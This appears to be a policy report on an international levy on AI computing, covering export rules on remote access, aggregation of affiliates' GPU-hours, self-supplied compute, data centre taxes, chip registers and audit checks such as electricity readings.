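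The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape the requirement by choosing not to find out. This is a sensible standard for punishing an exporter but a poor one for calculating tax, because a customer should owe the same levy on the same use whether or not its provider discovered its parent company. A levy could base the amount due on actual ownership and reserve penalties for providers that ignored obvious signs.

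Ownership and use can also change after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to supply significant computing to a covered customer, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers at that level before the rule's publication have 90 days from its start, until 17 February 2027.

### What companies have to report

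The licence application is the main way the government learns about covered customers. The rule also provides for regular reports, but these cover chip shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that these American companies are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, whereas Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting.

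A monthly report of shipments would help a tax authority check how many chips a provider has, but it would not show which customers used them or for how long. For a levy, providers would have to report GPU-hours, and if the levy had a threshold, they would also have to group customers by ultimate parent company.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, also depends on how the customer uses the chips. A data centre may supply 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations without a licence, but the exemption would presumably no longer apply if the retailer trained a language model on the same chips at night. KYC records can establish that the customer is a retailer, but not what it runs on the chips.

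### Doubts about enforcement

It is too early to judge the rule by its results, since existing suppliers have until February to obtain licences. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements "significant but contestable". Its suggestion about separating customers also points to an obvious way to avoid the threshold, though this will fail if officials still consider the sites linked.

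The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with one of the Bureau's rules. The Bureau will have to interpret definitions that other officials drafted.

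Most of the relevant records are also abroad. The United States claims authority over a data centre in Malaysia because of the American chips inside it, but American inspectors can't read its customer files at will. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips, and companies involved could lose access to American exports. Stan reports that American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

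An international levy would have an advantage over this arrangement because Malaysia's own tax inspectors could demand the records if Malaysia joined the agreement. Customers would also have less reason to deceive the inspectors, since hiding from the levy would save a developer less than 1% of its rent, whereas a Chinese developer that hides its identity from the American government may gain access to computing it couldn't otherwise rent. Few companies would set up a chain of shell companies for that saving, but many large developers already have several affiliates they could use.

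### Five affiliates at three providers

Suppose developers that use at least 20 million weighted GPU-hours a year owe a levy of two cents on every hour, and those that use fewer owe nothing. A Canadian developer buys computing through five companies. It owns four outright and holds 60% of the fifth, a joint venture.

| Company | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Total (million weighted GPU-hours) |
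|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research subsidiary | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Product subsidiary | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| German subsidiary | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Singapore subsidiary | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Joint venture | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 11 | 36 |

The group uses 36 million hours and should pay $720,000. Whether anyone notices depends on which records they can combine.

| Records combined | Largest total they reveal | Above 20 million? |
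|---|---|---|
| One company at one provider | 7 million | No |
| One company at all three providers | 9 million | No |
| All companies with the same parent at one provider | 15 million | No |
| All companies with the same parent at all three providers | 36 million | Yes |

Even if each provider keeps excellent KYC records, someone has to combine the three providers' totals, and the providers have to identify the Canadian parent in the same way. Provider B could correctly identify the parent behind all three of its customers and still see only 15 million hours.

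Company names are unreliable identifiers because they can be spelled or abbreviated in different ways. Financial markets already identify companies by a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier. The records for these codes can include a company's ultimate parent, defined as the company at the top of the group that includes the others in its consolidated accounts. A levy could require this code on every large cloud contract. The definition would also settle the joint venture case, since the Canadian developer's consolidated accounts would normally include a company it controls.

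The November rule would not reveal the total either, even if the parent were Chinese. The group's 36 million weighted hours are equivalent to about 4,110 H100s running all year, or 65 million TPP. Suppose provider A divided its share evenly between two unlinked data centres, provider B among three and provider C between two. None of the seven sites would supply more than 10 million TPP, so each would stay below the threshold, even though the group's total was more than five times the threshold. The rule adds up computing by site because it regulates data centres, but a levy that exempts small developers would need to add it up by owner.

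Replacing the threshold with an allowance of one million hours for every developer would make the problem much smaller. The group would then owe $700,000, or $620,000 if it claimed the allowance once for each of its five companies. Splitting would save it $80,000, compared with $720,000 under the threshold.

### Where ownership records fail

The example assumes that every company has one identifiable parent. A joint venture owned equally by two developers may have none. The authority could divide its hours between them, but each would then need to know the venture's use to complete its own return. A merger in June also raises the question of whether to combine the companies' hours from the first half of the year. The simplest rule would be to assign each company's hours for the whole year to the group that owns it at the end of the year, but groups could then time sales of subsidiaries to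 stay below the threshold.

If the law counts the government as the ultimate parent, a state oil company, a public university and a state AI laboratory become one developer with one allowance. The law should probably treat the highest company or institution below the government as the ultimate parent instead. A government could then divide a national laboratory into several institutions to claim more allowances, although the saving from an allowance of $20,000 each would hardly justify it.

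If the Singapore subsidiary bought its 5 million hours through a reseller, provider B's records would show only the reseller. The reseller would have to pass on the subsidiary's code, at least for large purchases.

Records also go out of date, because a provider may check a customer when they sign a contract and not again until renewal. The authority could ask large customers to confirm their parent company once a year and compare the answers with payment data. If two customers pay from the same bank account, an auditor has good reason to ask whether they share an owner, though the account alone doesn't prove it.

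### Keeping a developer's total secret

Combining the records solves the aggregation problem, but it also creates a new secret, the developer's total computing. In the example, the authority that adds up the three providers' reports learns the Canadian developer's total, of which each provider knows only a part. An international database would hold the same figure for every large developer.

Tax authorities already handle a similar problem with bank accounts. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks in more than 100 countries and territories identify customers who are tax residents elsewhere. Each year a bank reports these customers' names, tax numbers, balances and certain income to its own tax authority, which sends the information to the authority where each customer lives. The bank must also identify the people who control some companies that mainly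 hold investments.

A levy could use the same route. Suppose provider A's chips are in the United States, provider B's in Malaysia and provider C's in Germany. Each country's tax authority would receive the local figure and send it to the tax authority in Canada, where the parent company is based. Malaysia's authority would know only its local figure of 15 million hours, while Canada's would know the total of 36 million. The international agency would need the money and the national totals, but not the developers' names.

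Canada would gain little information it couldn't already demand from a Canadian company. But it would have a reason to be generous with exemptions if the refunds came out of money meant for the agency. The agreement could charge refunds to the home state's contribution, so a government that approved a false claim would pay for it.

The comparison with bank data has limits. The United States doesn't take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It collects information from foreign banks under its own law and sends less in return. An exchange of computing records without American participation would miss chip use in the country with the most data centres. Computing records would also be more sensitive than most bank account records. In 2019 a hacker copied data on millions of people from Bulgaria's revenue agency, including some received from abroad. Leaked computing records on only 30 developers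 could be more useful to a foreign government than all of that data.

The bank standard generally restricts the information to tax purposes, and a levy would need the same restriction. Without it, American officials could search the levy's records for breaches of the November rule, which would give Chinese developers a much stronger reason to hide their ownership than a charge of two cents an hour. Some governments might also refuse to send information that could lead to sanctions on their own data centres.

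The authority can avoid most of these disclosures by collecting ownership records only from groups that claim a refund. Each group would list its affiliates, and its home authority could then ask the providers how much compute those affiliates used. OpenAI or Google would have no reason to claim a refund under a threshold of 20 million hours, so nobody would need to assemble their totals. If the five affiliates in the example applied separately, the authority could use their codes to trace them to the same Canadian parent and add up their claims.

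## Computing that no cloud provider bills

A levy collected by cloud providers can cover only the computing they sell. It would miss self-supplied compute, which is computing that an organisation performs for its own use on machines it controls. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, no customer receives an invoice and nobody outside Google counts the hours. Governments would have to find another way to charge for those hours or forgo the revenue.

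### Who runs AI on their own machines

A cloud company can train and run its own models on the same servers it rents to customers, as Google does. Some developers own their data centres. Meta has no cloud division, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has mostly used its own Colossus sites in Memphis. Companies and universities can download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers. Governments and armed forces also have their own clusters.

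The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which converts each chip to H100 equivalents by comparing peak rates. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, with about 16 million of them running by then, assuming installation takes three months.

| Holder | Own use at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Reliability |
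|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Google's other internal uses, such as search and advertising | About 0.7 million | Remainder after DeepMind's share |
| Meta's AI laboratory, on Meta's own chips | 0.9 million | 90% interval of 0.5 to 1.5 million |
| Meta's other uses, mainly recommending posts and advertisements | About 0.8 million | Remainder after the laboratory's share |
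| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 90% interval of 0.55 to 0.70 million |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's own AI work | No estimate | |
| Other companies, universities and public laboratories | No separate estimate | |
| Armed forces | No estimate | |

The rows with figures add up to about 4.6 million, or 29% of the computing in operation. The true share must be higher, because this total leaves out the last three rows and Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing, but it does not estimate how much of that they rent out.

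The split within each company is partly guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served Google Cloud in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share of each half. DeepMind's total includes perhaps 0.6 million H100 equivalents that serve Google Cloud's paying customers, who are billed for tokens or a subscription, not for GPU-hours. For Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI assumes a share between 33% and 80%, and calls its own figure "vibe-sy".

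Smaller owners are even harder to count. The five American hyperscalers, Chinese companies and SpaceXAI own about four-fifths of the total, which leaves roughly 4 million H100 equivalents for everyone else. Neo-clouds, which bill their customers, probably own most of that. The other owners include companies that want more control or privacy, and the American national laboratories, which use large GPU clusters for simulations and AI. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to government-supported "sovereign AI" projects, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of these projects.

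### A levy on cloud invoices alone

If governments charged two cents per weighted GPU-hour, but only on hours that a cloud provider bills, an H100 in use all year would incur $175. The next table applies that charge to the median estimates in Epoch AI's survey of five developers.

| Developer | Computing used (H100 equivalents) | Levy on every hour | Levy on cloud invoices only |
|---|---|---|---|
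| OpenAI | 1.74 million | $305 million | $305 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | $277 million | $0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | $208 million | $208 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | $175 million | $16 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | $108 million | $0 |
| Total | 6.13 million | $1,073 million | $529 million |

The levy would lose half its revenue from these developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic would pay 97% of what remained. DeepMind used almost as much computing as OpenAI and would pay nothing. The companies that avoided the levy would often be those whose computing already costs the least. Epoch AI estimates that Google's computing costs it less than $1 per H100-hour, because it uses its own TPUs and pays no profit margin to a cloud company.

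The levy could also cover the same machines at some times and not others. SpaceX has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. While xAI trained its own models there, a levy on invoices would have raised nothing from the site. Under the rental it would raise about $53 million a year, although the chips and the kind of work are much the same. Anthropic was also planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A company wouldn't buy chips instead of renting them just to avoid a charge of two cents an hour, but the levy would lose revenue whenever a company did so for other reasons.

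### Wyden's minimum receipts

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff faced the same problem when designing Senator Wyden's data centre tax, which would take a low single-digit percentage of each site's gross receipts. A company that uses its own site has no receipts to report. The staff therefore propose calculating a "deemed minimum" from the site's costs and taxing the greater of that minimum and the actual receipts.

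The minimum consists of a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on rent, wages, electricity and similar items, and a markup that reflects profits in the technology industry. The staff haven't set the portions or the markup, so this example uses invented ones. A company runs 100,000 B200s for its own models at a site that draws an average of 200 megawatts.

| Item | Amount counted for the year |
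|---|---|
| One-fifth of $5 billion of servers and network equipment | $1,000 million |
| One twenty-fifth of $2.5 billion of buildings, power supply and cooling | $100 million |
| Rent for the land | $10 million |
| Wages | $30 million |
| Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $140 million |
| Total costs | $1,280 million |
| Markup of 25% | $320 million |
| Deemed minimum receipts | $1,600 million |

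At a rate of 2.5%, the company would owe $40 million, almost the same as the $39.8 million it would owe at two cents per weighted GPU-hour.

The company would owe more if it rented the chips out instead. Epoch AI cites a price of $3.30 an hour for GB200s, which are similar chips, on long contracts in August 2025. At that price, the site would bring in $2.9 billion and the company would owe $72 million in tax. It would still pay 45% less by keeping the chips for itself. Closing that gap would require a markup of about 126%.

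Using costs as the base also favours companies with cheap chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 with a similar peak computing rate. Two sites with the same computing power could therefore have very different deemed receipts, whereas a charge on weighted hours would treat them alike. The tax also covers whole data centres, so it would apply even to a site that mostly stores photographs.

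The minimum applies to every site that a "massive" operator owns, leases or runs. The staff suggest defining such an operator as one whose data centre assets cost more than $25 billion. The minimum also applies to any site that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres. The staff would extend it to sites that the largest companies control through loans or guarantees without owning them, which should stop a hyperscaler from putting its data centres in a separate company.

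But a developer could spend $20 billion and stay below the $25 billion threshold. At the invented site's prices, that would buy about 267,000 B200s, roughly as much computing as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. If the developer used them only for its own work, it would have neither actual nor deemed receipts and would pay nothing. An international levy would need a much lower threshold to use the staff's method.

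The staff would exempt a small, directly owned corporate IT department that serves the company's own workforce, unless the company sells AI, cloud computing or anything similar. They would also exempt small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler. Equipment from before 2024 would reduce the tax for all but the largest companies. In the paper's example, a site with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 gets a 20% reduction. The staff have not decided what to do about data centres abroad that serve American customers, and they don't mention government or military sites.

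### Taxing companies that make no profit

A company owes a tax on receipts whether or not it can afford it. Michel (2026) illustrates this in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The example is a hypothetical data centre that cost $1 billion and has revenue of $220 million. Its profit margin is 15%, so its profit before tax is $33 million. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, nothing would be left. With a margin of 10%, total taxes would exceed the profit in four of the 12 places compared.

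The calculation assumes that the data centre can't raise its prices, and it doesn't seem to allow for deducting the new tax from taxable income. The basic point is still right, and it applies more strongly to deemed receipts, because a site can owe tax before it has earned anything. Michel adds that a tax on revenue most burdens operators with low margins, which may not be the hyperscalers that Wyden has in mind.

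How much this matters for a levy depends on the rate. A levy of two cents on a $3 hour is about 0.7% of revenue, or $1.5 million for Michel's data centre, which is 4% of its profit. That is noticeable but unlikely to close the site. One reason not to tie this charge to profit is that an agency would have to inspect a loss-making developer as carefully as a profitable one, and several of the leading developers make losses.

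### Declared hours and audits

The most direct remedy is to require owners to declare their own GPU-hours. This measures the same thing as the charge on rented chips, so in principle it doesn't include anyone wrongly. It misses owners who don't file and any hours that others leave out of their declarations.

Large owners would have little trouble finding the figures. Google's finance chief has said how its computing divides between the cloud business and other uses, so the company almost certainly keeps track. A working chip is always available to its owner, so the return needs only the number of chips of each type and the dates they started and stopped working.

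Companies that both rent out chips and use them pose a harder problem. If a cloud provider owes nothing on unsold chips, it has a reason to report chips it uses lightly itself as unsold. Epoch AI puts Google's working fleet at 3.4 million H100 equivalents, so relabelling a tenth of it would save Google $60 million a year. The law could apply the levy to the whole fleet and let the provider deduct only the hours when it can show that a chip was available to rent and idle.

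Auditors could compare a company's levy return with its income tax return, where a profitable company deducts the cost of its servers. At the American corporate rate of 21%, the deduction for the invented site's $5 billion of equipment is worth $1.05 billion, while the levy on its chips over five years would come to $199 million. The company would not want to lose that deduction by hiding the servers from the tax office. Power readings could serve as a further check. Comparing returns works less well for universities and public laboratories, which often pay no income tax and so have no deduction to claim.

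### A register of chips

Irwin and colleagues regard companies that host their own models as an unsolved problem for their token tax, because no cloud provider stands between such a company and the government. They take up an earlier proposal for an international register of advanced GPUs, and suggest researching whether such a register is feasible and whether chips could report their own use.

With a register, governments could charge for installed capacity. Each entry would give a chip's type, owner and location, and the owner would pay for 8,760 weighted hours per chip each year. The hypothetical site would owe $39.8 million whether or not it ran any models. The charge would wrongly include spare chips in a storeroom, broken ones awaiting repair and new ones waiting for a power connection. Owners could avoid some of these charges by reporting when each chip enters and leaves service, but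 the register would then depend on their own reports, as a self-assessed return does.

Local governments already tax installed computers. AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* reports that Prince William County in Virginia raised its tax on computers and peripherals from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value, and that Henrico County raised its tax on data centre equipment from $0.40 to $2.60 in 2025. At Prince William's rate, the invented site would owe $185 million in a year if the county assessed its equipment at full cost. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in taxes from data centres this year.

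These counties show that owners of large data centres will declare their equipment and pay far more than two cents an hour on it. But county taxes apply to a computer's value, which normally falls as it ages, and they cover office laptops as well as H100s. An international register would have to list the model of every chip, and someone would have to update it when chips changed hands. Chip makers can't keep the register current alone, because they often deliver to a server assembler and may not know where their chips end up.

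Smuggled chips would also be missing from the levy base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, the levy would lose about $18 million a year, or 0.6% of what it would raise if it covered all 16 million working H100 equivalents.

Capacity charges work badly when they are based on equipment that has little to do with computing. In June 2026 the Virginia Senate's finance committee proposed a fee on data centres' diesel generators of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). A site with 250 megawatts of diesel generators would owe about $10 million, while a site with the same chips but batteries instead of generators would owe nothing.

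### A charge when chips are sold

Governments could instead collect the whole levy when a chip leaves its maker. A B200 that runs for five years would incur a levy of $1,989 at two cents per weighted hour, so the maker could add that amount to the price. Very few companies would have to file returns. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon).

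This charge is based on a chip's expected use over its life. If that life is assumed to be five years, a buyer who retires the chip after three has paid for two years of computing that never happened, while one who keeps it for eight pays nothing for the last three. The charge would already have been paid on smuggled chips, which is an advantage over a register, and no government would need to know who was using them.

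Two groups of chips would escape the levy. The first is chips already installed, though their share of the total would shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, the levy would have covered two-thirds of the stock by the end of its first year and eight-ninths by the end of its second. The second group is chips that a company designs for itself. TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's fleet, and Google doesn't sell them, so the law would have to charge for them when the manufacturer delivers them.

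Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment among the ways to tax AI, along with a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A tariff and an export fee would both miss chips used in the country that makes them. A levy on all deliveries would cover those chips, but it would collect most of the money in a few manufacturing countries, which could then withhold it.

*State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025) finds that most American states exempt servers from sales tax, in line with the principle that governments shouldn't tax what businesses buy to produce something else, because the tax becomes part of the price at every later stage. This objection applies to any levy on computing, however governments collect it, but it matters less at a few percent of a chip's price than at a normal sales tax rate. Virginia's exemption is one of the largest. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds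 New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that data centre operators there made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year. The exemption is also useful for a levy, since operators already report these purchases to claim it.

### A charge on electricity

Virginia kept the exemption and chose to tax electricity. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. The state may keep up to $600 million a year, the tax on 54.5 terawatt-hours, and returns anything above that to the operators, less administrative costs.

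The electricity supplier adds Virginia's tax on data centers' electricity consumption to the bill as a separate line. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that when several companies share a site, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. An operator with its own power plant has to report its consumption and pay the state directly. The tax therefore covers Google's own computing, which charges on cloud invoices can't cover, as well as rented clusters.

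An H100 needs about 1,450 watts including its share of the server, according to Epoch AI, so Virginia's tax comes to about 1.6 cents per H100-hour before cooling. Companies there already pay almost as much as the illustrative levy of two cents.

Electricity is a poor measure of AI computing. The meter covers cooling and lighting as well as the chips, and a data centre that hosts email pays the same rate as one that trains models. A tax on electricity also favours new chips, as a tax on unweighted GPU-hours does. A GB200 has 2.53 times the H100's peak rate but draws only 1.44 times the power, so the same nominal work incurs 43% less tax.

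Virginia's definition leaves out small and mixed-use sites. A taxable data centre must have equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, enough for several hundred H100s, and its main purpose must be to store and process data. A factory that trains models on site would probably not be taxed. Sites that mainly provide internet access or communications don't pay either.

Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, reports that the state collected about $26 million from the tax for July and August, but the regulator had expected about $100 million. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average load of 1.6 gigawatts, and $100 million to 6.1 gigawatts. Late payments could explain much of the shortfall, or suppliers may not yet have identified every customer that counts as a data centre. Kutner (2026), in *Spanberger's new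 data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*, reports that officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year. Two months are too few to judge the tax, but they suggest that accurate metering isn't enough to identify everyone who owes it.

### The same site under each charge

The differences are clearest when a site is shut down. The table shows what the owner of 100,000 B200s would pay in a normal year and in a year when it switched the chips off for six months.

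| Charge | Normal year | Chips off for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Declared GPU-hours, at two cents per weighted hour | $39.8 million | $19.9 million |
| Wyden's deemed receipts, at 2.5% | $40.0 million | $37.8 million |
| Installed capacity, from a register | $39.8 million | $39.8 million |
| Sale of the chips, spread over five years | $39.8 million | $39.8 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax | $19.3 million | $9.6 million |

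Only declared hours and electricity track use, and electricity favours some chips over others. Declared hours are therefore the best base for large owners, and auditors could use a register to see which chips to look for. For an owner that kept poor records, charging for installed capacity would be a reasonable default. It would usually give nearly the same result, because companies rarely switch off equipment this expensive.

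### What a small-user exemption would cost

Some owners are too small to be worth auditing, and the annual allowance of one million weighted hours would exempt those with up to 114 H100s. If 5,000 companies and universities each had 100 H100s, exempting them would leave out 500,000 H100s and reduce revenue by $88 million a year, about 3% of a $2.8 billion levy on all working chips. Each would otherwise owe $17,520 a year, and filing and auditing its return could use up much of that.

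Exempting every company below Wyden's $25 billion threshold would cost far more. At the hypothetical site's prices, a company just below the threshold could have 333,000 B200s, and would otherwise owe a levy of $133 million a year. Exempting that one company would lose more revenue than exempting all 5,000 small owners.

An exemption based on the kind of organisation would be harder to apply than one based on size. A bank's IT department serves the bank's own workforce but could run thousands of GPUs, and the staff paper doesn't define "small". H.R. 10044 has a similar problem because it taxes companies that deploy open-weight models only if they use them to reduce workforce costs. Counting chips avoids both problems, but the authority would have to combine subsidiaries, as it must for rented computing, and count a group's owned and rented chips together so that the group gets only one allowance.

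### Military clusters

No government is likely to let foreign officials count the chips in a military data centre. They could infer something from the count about the state's ability to break codes, analyse intelligence or design weapons, and the location might become a target. An audit by the state's own tax office would keep the count secret but give other states little assurance that it was accurate. A state that paid honestly could also expose the scale of its military computing, because anyone who knew its total payment and its companies' share could work out the difference.

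Levy revenue matters less for military clusters than for those of Google or Meta. If armed forces held 5% of the 16 million working H100 equivalents, a share invented for illustration, exempting them would reduce revenue by $140 million a year. A state would also pay the levy on its own machines from its budget, as it does its membership dues. States could therefore exempt military clusters and make up the difference through slightly higher dues.

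Governments could move other computing into the exemption, for example by placing a national AI laboratory under the defence ministry or letting a defence contractor train commercial models on an exempt cluster. A levy could limit this by borrowing a condition from MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL exempts warships, but it exempts other state-owned ships only while they are on non-commercial government service. If the levy exempted a state's machines on the same condition, a public laboratory would owe the charge on any hours it rented to companies. Outsiders would still struggle to check what happened inside a secret site.

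Charging the levy when chips are sold would avoid much of this problem. The chip maker would pay the same amount on every chip, including those sold to an army, and wouldn't have to tell the agency who had bought them. States that make their own military chips could still escape the charge, and other states would have to forgo refunds, since a refund claim would reveal how many chips they had.

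## Checking the reported figures

The figures come from a company that stands to gain by reporting less, whether a cloud provider files the levy return or an owner declares its own chips. Each government would also have to rely on other countries' tax offices. Governments need to decide how accurate the figures must be, then find the cheapest checks that achieve that accuracy.

### How reliable is reliable enough

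A reported figure is reliable enough to base the levy on if its remaining errors cost less than correcting them would, and if those errors don't always favour the same payers.

Random errors largely cancel out. Suppose 100 providers each owe $5 million, and each return is typically wrong by 10%, too high as often as too low. A single bill may be wrong by $500,000, but the total of $500 million will typically be wrong by only about $5 million, or 1%.

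Bias doesn't cancel out. If every meter reads 10% low, governments can raise the rate by a ninth and collect the same amount. But if only one manufacturer's chips read low, that manufacturer's customers pay less than everyone else, and raising the rate doesn't correct this. Deliberate under-reporting is a bias the payer controls, and it will probably grow if nobody looks for it.

The tolerable error depends on the rate. The table shows how much money an error moves on $1 billion of computing.

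| Rate | Levy | Effect of a 5% error | Effect of a 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.5% | $5 million | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| 3% | $30 million | $1.5 million | $9 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $5 million | $30 million |

At a levy rate of 0.5%, even a 30% error, the margin that the EU allows in estimates of training compute, changes the amount due by only $1.5 million. At 10%, a 5% error changes it by more than three times as much. The amount in doubt should also limit what governments spend on checking. An audit at Curl's price of roughly $200,000 makes sense when $1.5 million is in doubt, but not when $50,000 is.

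Penalties can make up for incomplete checks. If audits catch one in five companies that under-report, a fine of more than four times the missing levy, on top of the levy itself, would make under-reporting lose money on average.

### Why a treaty needs stricter checks

A treaty that limits dangerous training can't rely on averages or fines, because a fine doesn't undo the training of a model. It may also have to detect very small amounts of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties, one of which would regulate training above 10^21 operations. At the pace of the Llama run, a single server with eight H100s could reach that level in about four days. The levy on that work would be about $16, so failing to collect it would barely affect tax revenue.

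Developers may care more about secrecy than about the charge. A provider that rented out 80% of its 100,000 H100s all year would owe about $14 million, or $17.5 million if it paid the levy on the whole fleet. Some providers might pay the extra $3.5 million to avoid showing auditors how much of their capacity they had sold. The law could offer that choice because the agency would lose nothing, whereas a treaty inspector could not accept money instead of access.

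### Matching returns with customers' accounts

The least intrusive check uses records that companies already keep. A developer that rents GPUs normally deducts the rent from its taxable profit, so it has a reason to record the full amount. An auditor can add up what a provider's largest customers paid and compare the total with the provider's return.

Accounts are in dollars, however, while the return is in hours. If a customer paid $30 million and prices ranged from $2 to $3.30 per GPU-hour, the payment could have bought between 9 million and 15 million GPU-hours. The auditor therefore also needs the contracts or invoices.

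*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a fuller version for US export controls, called a compute provisioning audit. Twice a year, a provider would compare each customer's logged use with the hours billed. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium because a sophisticated company could still evade it. The rating is their judgement rather than the result of a trial, and nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

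Checking a provider's figures against its customers' accounts is weak when no ordinary sale takes place. A cloud company may supply computing in return for shares in a developer, and the developer's accounts may then show no rental expense for it. Customers' accounts also contain nothing about the chips a provider uses for its own work.

### Chip sales records

Sales records do cover those chips, so if a company bought 50,000 GPUs and declares hours for 40,000, an auditor can ask what happened to the other 10,000.

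*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures appear to be in H100 equivalents, so if the levy missed all 3.4 million, it would lose about $590 million a year, or a sixth of the total. The real loss should be smaller, because many of these owners are ordinary companies that file tax returns.

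Auditors can also take a random sample of chips and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records to the building where it ended up. Avellar and Grunewald describe this check and rate its effectiveness as low. People can forge documents, and many chips pass through a few large distributors to a much larger number of small resellers. Even a genuine sales record doesn't show when the owner switched the chip on or retired it.

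### Electricity readings

An electricity meter is useful because the utility reads it and wants payment for every kilowatt-hour. Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs, and each draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the server and cooling. With every GPU busy, the site draws 140 megawatts. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the meter should then record about 302,000 megawatt-hours, and the site can supply at most 216 million GPU-hours.

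The auditor divides the electricity by the reported hours and compares the result with 1.4 kilowatt-hours. In the table, an idle GPU draws a fifth as much power as a busy one.

| What happened at the site | Meter reading (megawatt-hours) | Reported GPU-hours | Kilowatt-hours per reported hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips busy, full report | 302,400 | 216 million | 1.40 |
| All chips busy, 10% left out | 302,400 | 194.4 million | 1.56 |
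| Half the chips idle, full report | 181,440 | 216 million | 0.84 |
| Half the chips idle, 40% left out | 181,440 | 129.6 million | 1.40 |

The second row would justify questions, but it wouldn't prove that the operator had left anything out. The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption, and a site with inefficient cooling could reach 1.56 even if its operator reported everything.

In the last row, the site's figures look normal although 40% of the hours are missing. Customers owe the levy on reserved chips even when the chips are idle, but idle chips use little electricity. A high ratio of electricity to reported hours is therefore a reason to suspect missing hours, but a normal ratio is only weak evidence that the report is complete. The auditor also has to know about any generators on the site, because their output doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

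Electricity use is an even poorer guide to the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the number format. An operator can do its declared work with little energy per operation and use the energy it saves for work it doesn't declare.

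In their tests, an operator could hide extra work equal to 41% of what the chip could do in the declared 16-bit format, without using more electricity than an honest run might. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, and the chip processes those twice as fast. Such hidden work would undermine a charge on operations but matter much less for a charge on hours.

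The timing of power use can show what kind of work a site is doing, because a large training run's power dips each time its chips exchange data, usually about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings from a whole data centre. Their software found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

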